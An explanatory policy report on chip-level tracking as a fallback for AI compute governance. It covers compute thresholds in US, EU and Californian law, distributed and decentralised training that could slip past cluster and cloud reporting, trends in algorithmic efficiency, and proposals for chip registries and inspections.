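# Chip-level tracking as a fallback when AI training can no longer be seen at the cluster or cloud level

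## What cluster reporting shows and what chip-level tracking would add

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. The rules governments have adopted so far apply to whole training runs, or to the data centres and cloud companies that host them. Under chip-level tracking, a government or another trusted body would record who holds each AI chip, where it is and, as far as the hardware allows, what it is doing. Researchers have mostly proposed this as an addition to the existing rules. It could also serve as a fallback if developers began training advanced models in ways that data-centre reports and cloud records no longer revealed.

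### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the main examples. An Nvidia A100 or H100 cost between $10,000 and $40,000 when the magazine Asterisk published an early essay on compute governance. AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 chips of all kinds, according to the 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

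A cluster is a group of AI chips linked by fast connections to work on one training run, the long computation that produces a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

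*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as the largest cluster it recorded as of March 2025, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and a theoretical top speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed, Colossus would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law, in a little under six days. The same run would take 10,000 H100-equivalents nearly four months, and 1,000 of them more than three years. Real runs take longer because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from one another.

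### Why large training runs have been visible

The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, and the cluster needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. A site like that needs a grid connection, cooling and a very large building, so it is hard to hide from the power company or the neighbours. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading clusters had roughly doubled every year since 2019. If those trends held, the leading cluster of 2030 would contain two million chips and draw 9 gigawatts.

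Ownership is also concentrated. Companies' share of the computing power in the same dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the United States hosted about three quarters of the total, with China second at 15%. Supply is even more concentrated. The Leverhulme Centre points out that some steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. The 19 authors see four advantages for regulators in this. Large-scale compute is detectable, excludable (sellers can deny it to a buyer) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

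Big sites are easy to find for an authority that can question their owners, but much harder for anyone else. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and news for every large AI cluster they could find, and estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They found about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Ansari also notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

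### The two present vantage points

Governments have put such questions to two groups, the developers and owners of clusters, and the cloud companies that rent computing time to others.

The clearest example of cluster reporting was US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. This cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the White House's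 *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands federal oversight of frontier models on a voluntary basis but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The European Union has a compute threshold in force. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. This duty applies from the planning stage because training a large model "takes considerable planning", according to Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been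 able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

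California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. When the law was new, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The future of these state laws is less certain than that of the EU's rules, because a draft federal bill analysed in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) has a sweeping pre-emption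 clause that would override state AI laws.

SB 53 does not require anyone to declare a cluster. With the American order gone, the EU and California are left with reporting on models and training runs, and regulators depend on the developer's own figure for the size of a run. Ansari reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the UK and found that none provides an independent technical way to check that figure or to discover a run that a developer left out. California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem. The act, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

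Cloud providers are a second, partly independent source of information about AI training. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's or cloud provider's check of who a customer is and what the chips or computing time are for. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that cloud companies could keep records, verify customers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules, largely with data that they already collect for billing. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, and can often tell training from other work using such signals. In tests that Ansari cites, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The provider cannot confirm finer details, such as which data went into the model, without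 access to the customer's code and data.

Executive Order 14110 began to turn this into law by calling for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services and for reports when those customers trained highly capable models. The order's revocation removed that basis too. Even a full KYC regime would leave gaps, because each provider sees only its own customers and an organisation that runs its own chips on site has no provider. Heim and colleagues recommend that regulators close the second gap by treating the owner as a provider.

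### The assumption behind both

Cluster-level and cloud-level oversight both assume that dangerous training needs large clusters that somebody outside the developer can observe. The revoked American order counted a cluster only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single data center". The European and Californian thresholds count operations wherever they take place, so a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP spread over twenty small sites falls under SB 53 just as it would in one building. But if the developer kept quiet, the distributed run would be harder to discover, because twenty ordinary server rooms give a regulator much less reason to doubt a missing report than one large site does.

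The assumption could fail in two ways. Developers could spread a large run over many sites through distributed training, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies in that direction anyway. Or a dangerous model could come to need much less computation than it does now. California's legislators allowed for this second possibility in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. Chip-level tracking addresses dispersal fairly directly, because the run still needs a large number of chips in total. It helps less if computing requirements shrink, because regulators would have to notice smaller and smaller holdings of chips, eventually no larger than those many organisations have for ordinary reasons.

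### Three questions about one chip

A regulator that can no longer start from the cluster has to start from individual chips and ask who holds each one, where it is and what it is computing. The Asterisk essay organised compute governance around nearly the same three questions, and each calls for a different tool.

A chip registry records each chip's identity, who holds it, and its transfers, from manufacture to disposal. Tracking is manageable at the start of a chip's life. When the essay appeared, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove.

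Location verification is any method that lets an outside party confirm roughly where a chip is. In the version researchers discuss most, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its associated hardware that report on or limit its use, can only partly show what the chip is computing. The H100 already has internal counters for operations performed and for traffic to other chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a determined adversary. Even a tamper-proof counter would show how much work a chip had done but little about what the work was for.

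Suppose a small hosting firm owns 1,000 H100-equivalents. The registry correctly lists the firm as holder, and a location check confirms that the chips are in its building. But the firm rents the chips remotely to a customer in another country, who runs them at full speed for three months. The counters would show at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. If the customer rents equal capacity from twelve other firms for the same run, the total passes 10^26 FLOP, but each chip's record still looks like that of a chip doing ordinary commercial work. Somebody would have to connect the records, through KYC checks at all thirteen firms or evidence that the chips were exchanging data.

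The answers can also differ in other ways. If the firm sells its chips to a buyer in the same city and does not report the sale, the chips still pass the location check, but the registry names the wrong holder. If the firm moves the chips abroad and keeps them, the registry still names the right holder, and only the location check reveals the move.

### Where the idea came from

The argument for counting chips is older than the current laws. Researchers at OpenAI observed in 2020 that chips come from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable", a passage that the Asterisk essay quotes. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed a scheme in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of their computations. Inspectors would later check the snapshots against the training run that the developer had declared in advance, without seeing the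 most sensitive details of the model. This would reveal more about how chips are used than counting them can, but several technical parts of the scheme were still open research problems when the Asterisk essay appeared.

The same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald addressed the question of who holds the chips in a paper on smuggling to China, which proposed a registry backed by inspections. A 2024 report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors listed an international chip registry among twelve possible interventions. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne brought delay-based location checks into the discussion with a 2024 proposal, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reviews alongside registries.

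*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed a chip registry, also set out principles for limiting the harm of compute governance, including harm to privacy. The first was to exclude small-scale AI computing. The proposal was aimed at data centres the size of football fields and expressly exempted small academic clusters. A registry meant to catch training that has scattered into small holdings cannot exempt all of them, so it gives up part of the protection that made the original proposal easier to accept.

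Practical pressure for chip tracking has come mostly from trade policy. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Enforcing these controls requires knowing where a chip goes after its sale and whether it reaches a forbidden buyer through a third country, and Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to find this out. Smuggling therefore gave governments a reason to want registries and location checks before any large training run could no longer be seen, and it led to measures such as the Chip Security Act. But export enforcement requires less tracking than AI oversight would. BIS has to know whether a chip has gone to a place or holder its rules don't allow, but it has much less reason to follow a chip that never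 leaves the United States or to ask what a lawful owner is training on it.

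## How training could fall below the reach of cluster and cloud reporting

Large training runs have stayed visible mainly because the chips in a run exchange data constantly, and only a purpose-built cluster can carry the traffic. Researchers have found ways to cut that traffic, so a developer can now spread one run across distant sites or several cloud companies. Chips are also reaching more owners in more countries. The computing needed for any given capability keeps falling too, and that may be the hardest change to deal with.

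### Why distant sites can train together

In the standard approach, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, should change. The groups then combine their changes so that all the copies stay identical. In a conventional data centre this happens several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and each exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

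Sites can reduce the traffic between them by synchronising less often. Each site updates its own copy of the model perhaps a hundred times before sending out the total change. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the model they all started from and continue training from the result. The total change takes no more data to send than a single update, so exchanging it every hundred steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. The averaged model is still good because copies that start out identical and train on similar data do not drift very far apart in that time. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a version called DiLoCo, in which sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

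Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes first and the rest later. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, reports better training over slow links when each site sends fewer numbers to more partners.

These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from the experiments that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run of the same quality.

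### One company or many volunteers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy debates tend to confuse two situations. In one, a company coordinates a training run across several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In the other, which the paper calls decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet and nobody is in overall charge.

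Company runs of this kind barely reduce visibility for now, because each site is so large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts, well over twice what Colossus drew in March 2025. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split runs across distant sites.

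Decentralised training would be harder to govern because, with no central operator, a regulator would have no company to ask for a report and nobody to order to stop. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, no network yet ran without a central operator, but several start-ups were aiming to build one and had together raised about $145 million. The three researchers also see possible benefits, since decentralised training could counter the concentration of power in a few companies and let people train on private data without handing it over. If such models lag well behind the frontier and society has adequate defences, they think governments may not need to intervene at all.

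A well-funded developer might also keep its sites small on purpose. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman found that sites below the proposed reporting sizes could together exceed existing compute thresholds, though at higher cost than a single cluster. Rahman's recommended responses include chip tracking.

### How far published runs have got

A standard formula estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two of the six operations go into predicting the text and four into working out the corrections. The table applies the formula to four training runs over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the first three, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives that of Pluralis-8B.

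| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Factor below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 |

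At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, about 17 of them at a time, and each needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing, up from about 82% in INTELLECT-1. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 did better on some other tests. It also dates from 2023, so the comparison is good evidence that the method works at 72 billion parameters but little evidence about how it would perform at the frontier.

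Pluralis-8B was much smaller, but most of its 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency at 63% of a centralised H100 cluster's. Each participant held only one slice of the model, so an inspector visiting any one of them would have found neither a cluster nor a complete model.

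In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold, so on those trends internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade. Companies that can afford efficient data centres have little reason to train over the internet, and smaller firms would struggle to gather enough chips. Neither of the two runs from 2026 exceeds the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs, which lends its view some support.

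The number of chips volunteers could gather is very uncertain. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Training at that speed would pass the EU's threshold in about seven weeks. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so the figure gives only a rough magnitude. They also argue that export controls remain valuable, because low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, and because the largest companies can quickly adopt any improvement that helps them.

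The start-ups, however, want publicity and publish their methods and models. A developer with more money and a reason to hide would publish nothing, so the table gives a lower bound on what is possible.

### Runs split between cloud providers

A customer can weaken cloud oversight by splitting one training run across several providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the parts had to exchange too much data, but low-communication training removes much of that obstacle. Each provider may then see only an ordinary mid-sized customer. According to Ansari, the classifiers that recognise AI training also lose accuracy when a run spans several providers.

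Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. In the earlier example of thirteen hosting firms, each supplied at most 7.8% of a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a warning set at a tenth of the threshold would not be triggered at any of them. Pooling the firms' totals would reveal the run, as long as the firms could tell that they were serving the same customer.

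Providers might also notice a customer's machines exchanging data regularly with outside addresses. Kryś and colleagues think this could work in principle, but providers would have to share what they saw, and a careful operator could probably disguise the pattern. In 2025 the researchers judged that work on KYC checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up.

### More chips in more hands

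*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI later. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours an international halt to frontier development. He accepts that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. Anyone looking for the world's AI hardware today would therefore find most of it quickly.

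Barnett is concerned about the absolute number of chips outside those data centres, which can grow even while their share stays small. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents across Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in December 2025. One per cent of that is 157,000, and at theoretical top speed those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. A government could account for 99% of the world's AI computing and still miss enough chips for a training run above California's threshold, if the holders of the missing chips managed to combine them.

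Regulators can lose sight of chips in several ways. Small buyers purchase them lawfully, and the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Some chips are smuggled. Governments that expect future restrictions might stockpile them, and states may refuse to open military data centres to anyone. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. This would keep the hardware where a regulator can find it, but it would be a heavy burden on universities and firms with good reasons to own their machines.

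### Falling computing needs

Better algorithms, unlike dispersal, reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each FLOP, has grown about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 ÷ 6²) and 4.6 × 10^23 in three (10^26 ÷ 6³).

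Three years from now, the hypothetical hosting firm with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that capability in just over five days at top speed, about as long as Colossus would take today. This would take about as much computation as volunteers have already supplied over the internet to train Covenant-72B. Distributed training is still well short of the frontier, but efficiency gains would let it reach today's frontier capability.

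Other estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a factor of two to six a year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about three, and Barnett reports estimates from three to sixty.

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year (FLOP) | After two years | After three years | Time until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
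| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The rows diverge too quickly for any one of them to be a safe basis for planning. The sixfold figure describes the past, and the rate could slow. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments that need many chips, so a chip shortage would probably slow the discoveries too. Some recent gains come from letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which moves part of the computation from training to use. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance took a great deal of computation at that stage, it might be feasible only on large clusters that a government already monitored. The rate could also rise, because AI systems are taking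 over more of the research that produces the gains.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

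If Anthropic's own account is right, most of the year's Claude models fall outside the compute definition in California's SB 53. Anthropic's data centres are among the largest in the world, so the clusters remained visible even as the legal threshold stopped covering the models.

A short exchange on the forum LessWrong the next day set out the two readings. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) described the news as very bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since the compute they leave unmonitored might already be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov roughly guessed that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Claude Fable 5, a figure Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The disagreement matters because compute thresholds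 can still work when ordinary models need little compute, as long as dangerous models need a lot.

Efficiency gains have not reduced the leading companies' demand for chips either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The newest and most capable systems will probably keep coming from large sites for some time. But the cost of training a model to a given dangerous capability falls whether or not the leading companies move on to larger systems.

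### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Three that affect visibility are graded difficult to reverse: losing track of existing chips, losing track of new chip production, and advances in distributed training. With a great deal of political support, governments could in principle find and empty hidden facilities, but a wide scattering of chips might be permanent in practice.

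Continued algorithmic progress and new, far more efficient ways of building AI are "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a technique once others know it. Creating a catastrophically dangerous model is also in this group. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it, the weights are easy to copy, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

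Barnett considers successful tampering with chip monitoring reversible, because governments that stopped trusting the monitors could demand full access to the workloads or, at worst, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Barnett also considers states' refusal to accept international verification reversible, since leaders can change their minds.

These grades are one author's judgement, made without a scoring method, and Barnett measures every loss against the demanding goal of an international ban on training above a set size, with corresponding monitoring. Barnett acknowledges that a government that wanted only safety reports and legal liability would lose less from each development. Still, the order of the grades matters for chip tracking. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to follow than those already sold, so each year without records leaves more chips that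 are hard to track. Untracked chips also make both distributed training and algorithmic progress more dangerous, because people who want to avoid oversight can train on them.

### Signs that visibility is failing

Nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, and Barnett thinks governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. But some of the relevant quantities can already be measured.

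The size of the largest training run over ordinary internet links is the easiest indicator to follow. The current largest, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a public run above 10^25 would show that a loose group of participants could pass a threshold now in force. A fall in the efficiency penalty of distributed training would also suggest that large runs could be done this way, especially if it held with hundreds of sites. So would methods that let each site work on its own part of a model without waiting for the rest. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tested such a method on a small scale. Its best model, trained on a single machine, came close to a conventionally trained one, but its runs over the public internet did much worse.

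Regulators can also track how many capable models fall below legal thresholds. Anthropic's figures suggest that California's threshold already misses a good number. Lowering it would bring those models back under the rules, but each reduction moves cluster reporting closer to chip reporting. One proposed treaty would cover clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents.

The hardware indicator to watch is the gap between the number of chips manufacturers have sold and the number that can be located. Public records cover only a small part of the total. A government with access to sales records could account for many more, and if the gap kept widening despite that access, chips would be going to places the government could not see.

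The clearest sign of a hidden training run would be a model that needed more compute than its developer's known clusters and cloud accounts could have supplied. For example, a developer might release a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP to train at current efficiency, without any known access to that much compute. Investigators would first have to rule out other explanations, such as an unusually efficient method or training on a stronger model's outputs. If they could, they would have good evidence of a hidden run, but only after the model had been released.

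## Chip registries and the inspections that check them

No authority has a full list of AI chips, so nobody can say how many regulators have lost track of. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, reported that millions of AI chips existed, with no known central effort to track them. A chip registry would supply the list, but most of its entries would have to come from the companies that make, sell and own the chips. Some of those companies would have reasons to lie, so the proposals generally pair the registry with inspections. Inspectors need to check surprisingly few chips, but the cost of reaching them depends heavily on how many locations the chips are spread across.

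### One chip from the factory to the scrap heap

Suppose a registry covered every new AI chip. No such registry exists, so the life story of a chip that follows combines several proposals.

A chip's record starts at the factory, where the chip gets its identifier. The company that designs a chip usually hires another to make it, so the rules have to specify which of them files the entry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers and semiconductor suppliers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which the research group Convergence Analysis published before the 2024 US election, assigns the filing to vendors. Nvidia and AMD then held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could have started with two or three companies. That count leaves out chips that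 cloud companies design for themselves and never sell. An export-control registry can mostly ignore those, but in a registry for AI oversight it would be just as important to include them as Nvidia's.

A factory could also leave some chips off the list. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after home-made guns without serial numbers. They think under-reporting is unlikely, and building a secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely hard. Governments that were still worried could put instruments on the production lines or look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

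Once the chip goes on sale, some end customers buy directly from the designer and others from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. The rest buy through resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors and describes the resellers as many smaller firms worldwide. At each handover, the seller would report the transfer to the registry and the buyer would confirm it. Without the buyer's confirmation, a seller could name a customer who never received the chip.

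Server builders usually install several chips in one machine, which has its own serial number. The registry has to link each chip's serial number to the machine's, or an inspector looking at a rack would not know which chips should be inside.

Gaps in the ownership record are most likely between the distributor and the final owner. Under current US rules, Nvidia and server builders are responsible for what distributors and resellers do with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, the seller must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. But to enforce the law against a foreign reseller, BIS would need to see its books and perhaps visit its premises, which may be impractical without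 a formal arrangement with the other government.

Reporting is even harder to enforce when chips are resold between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found good American precedents for making US organisations report transfers of weapons and military technology, but none for enforcing such reports when neither party is American. The group suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A company that failed to report a sale could then lose access to American supply chains, including its next order of chips. The group expects US allies to object strongly to this as overreach.

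Proposals differ on what owners must do once they receive a chip. In Scher and Thiergart's version, owners or data-centre operators register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and a sale is incomplete until the registry lists the new owner and location.

Chips also fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At the same rate, a registry of ten million chips would have to record 45,000 replacements a year. Nearly all of these reports would presumably be honest, but an owner who had quietly sold a chip could also report it dead. The chip-owner directory in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore has to cover damage and loss as well as resale. A regulator could ask the owner to hand over the dead chip,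 or ask the manufacturer to confirm that it came back under warranty. An owner can't hand over a lost or stolen chip, so the best a regulator can do is investigate owners who lose too many.

Ansari compares a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping behind international nuclear inspections. For chips, the sum an inspector would do at each site is simple:

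expected holding = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sold or moved − chips retired

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. A plant that processes plutonium in liquid form always has some measurement error in its books, whereas chips can be counted individually. Missing nuclear material is somewhat easier to find, however, because it is radioactive. Scher and Thiergart point out that a stolen chip has no notable physical features and looks like any other computer part from a distance.

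### Who keeps the record and who reads it

The proposals agree fairly closely on unique identifiers and on some form of reporting, but they differ on who should hold the records and what the records are for. Shavit wants a directory so that inspectors enforcing limits on training know whose chips to examine. Sastry and colleagues want a ledger of transfers that auditors can use to detect diversion and decide who is liable for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the uses of computing power that a state declares from checking that it has no undeclared uses, and it proposes no single register.

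| Proposal | Keeper | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | The authority that enforces the training rules | Each chip's owner, from the factory through resale, damage and loss | Inspectors choosing which chips to examine |
| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | An international registry, operator left open | Transfers reported by producers, sellers and resellers | Auditors, with wider access left open |
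| Convergence Analysis (2024) | BIS | Registration at manufacture, then transfers | The US government |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | A central regulator | Owner and location of each chip | International inspectors |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) | An international technical body | Production volumes, specifications and sales | Inspectors and national regulators |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | No single keeper | Each state's declarations about its AI data centres and their uses | Other states, preferably through methods that hide sensitive details |

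A ledger of transfers and a register of holdings can catch different mistakes. A ledger lists whoever last received a chip as its owner, so one unreported sale leaves the wrong name in place indefinitely. A register of holdings relies on owners to declare what they have, so a chip that nobody declares disappears from it. A regulator with both could compare them. If the ledger shows that a firm received 400 chips but the firm declares 380, the regulator could ask about the other 20 before sending an inspector. Keeping both would mean more paperwork for owners, but most of the burden would fall on companies that already keep asset inventories.

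A US registry run by BIS could start sooner than an international one. Convergence Analysis thought an executive order would be enough to create it, although the president generally cannot add to BIS's funding without Congress. But a US registry would have little direct authority over chips that move between foreign companies. An international body could track those chips, but its members would have to let foreign officials see their companies' purchases. Sastry and colleagues say that policymakers should settle questions about privacy and misuse by oppressive governments before creating such a registry. As a compromise, each country could keep its owners' names to itself and share only the chip identifiers. That would reveal chips that were registered in two countries at once, or that had left one country's register without appearing in another's.

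Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting small, which avoids part of the problem. Allied states that already control the supply of the most advanced chips would first introduce unique identifiers and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report. They would then add a documented chain of custody and random audits, and only after that require security features in the hardware. This order makes sense because auditors need records to check the chips against. The proposal's weakness is that the registry would begin in the countries where chips are least likely to go missing.

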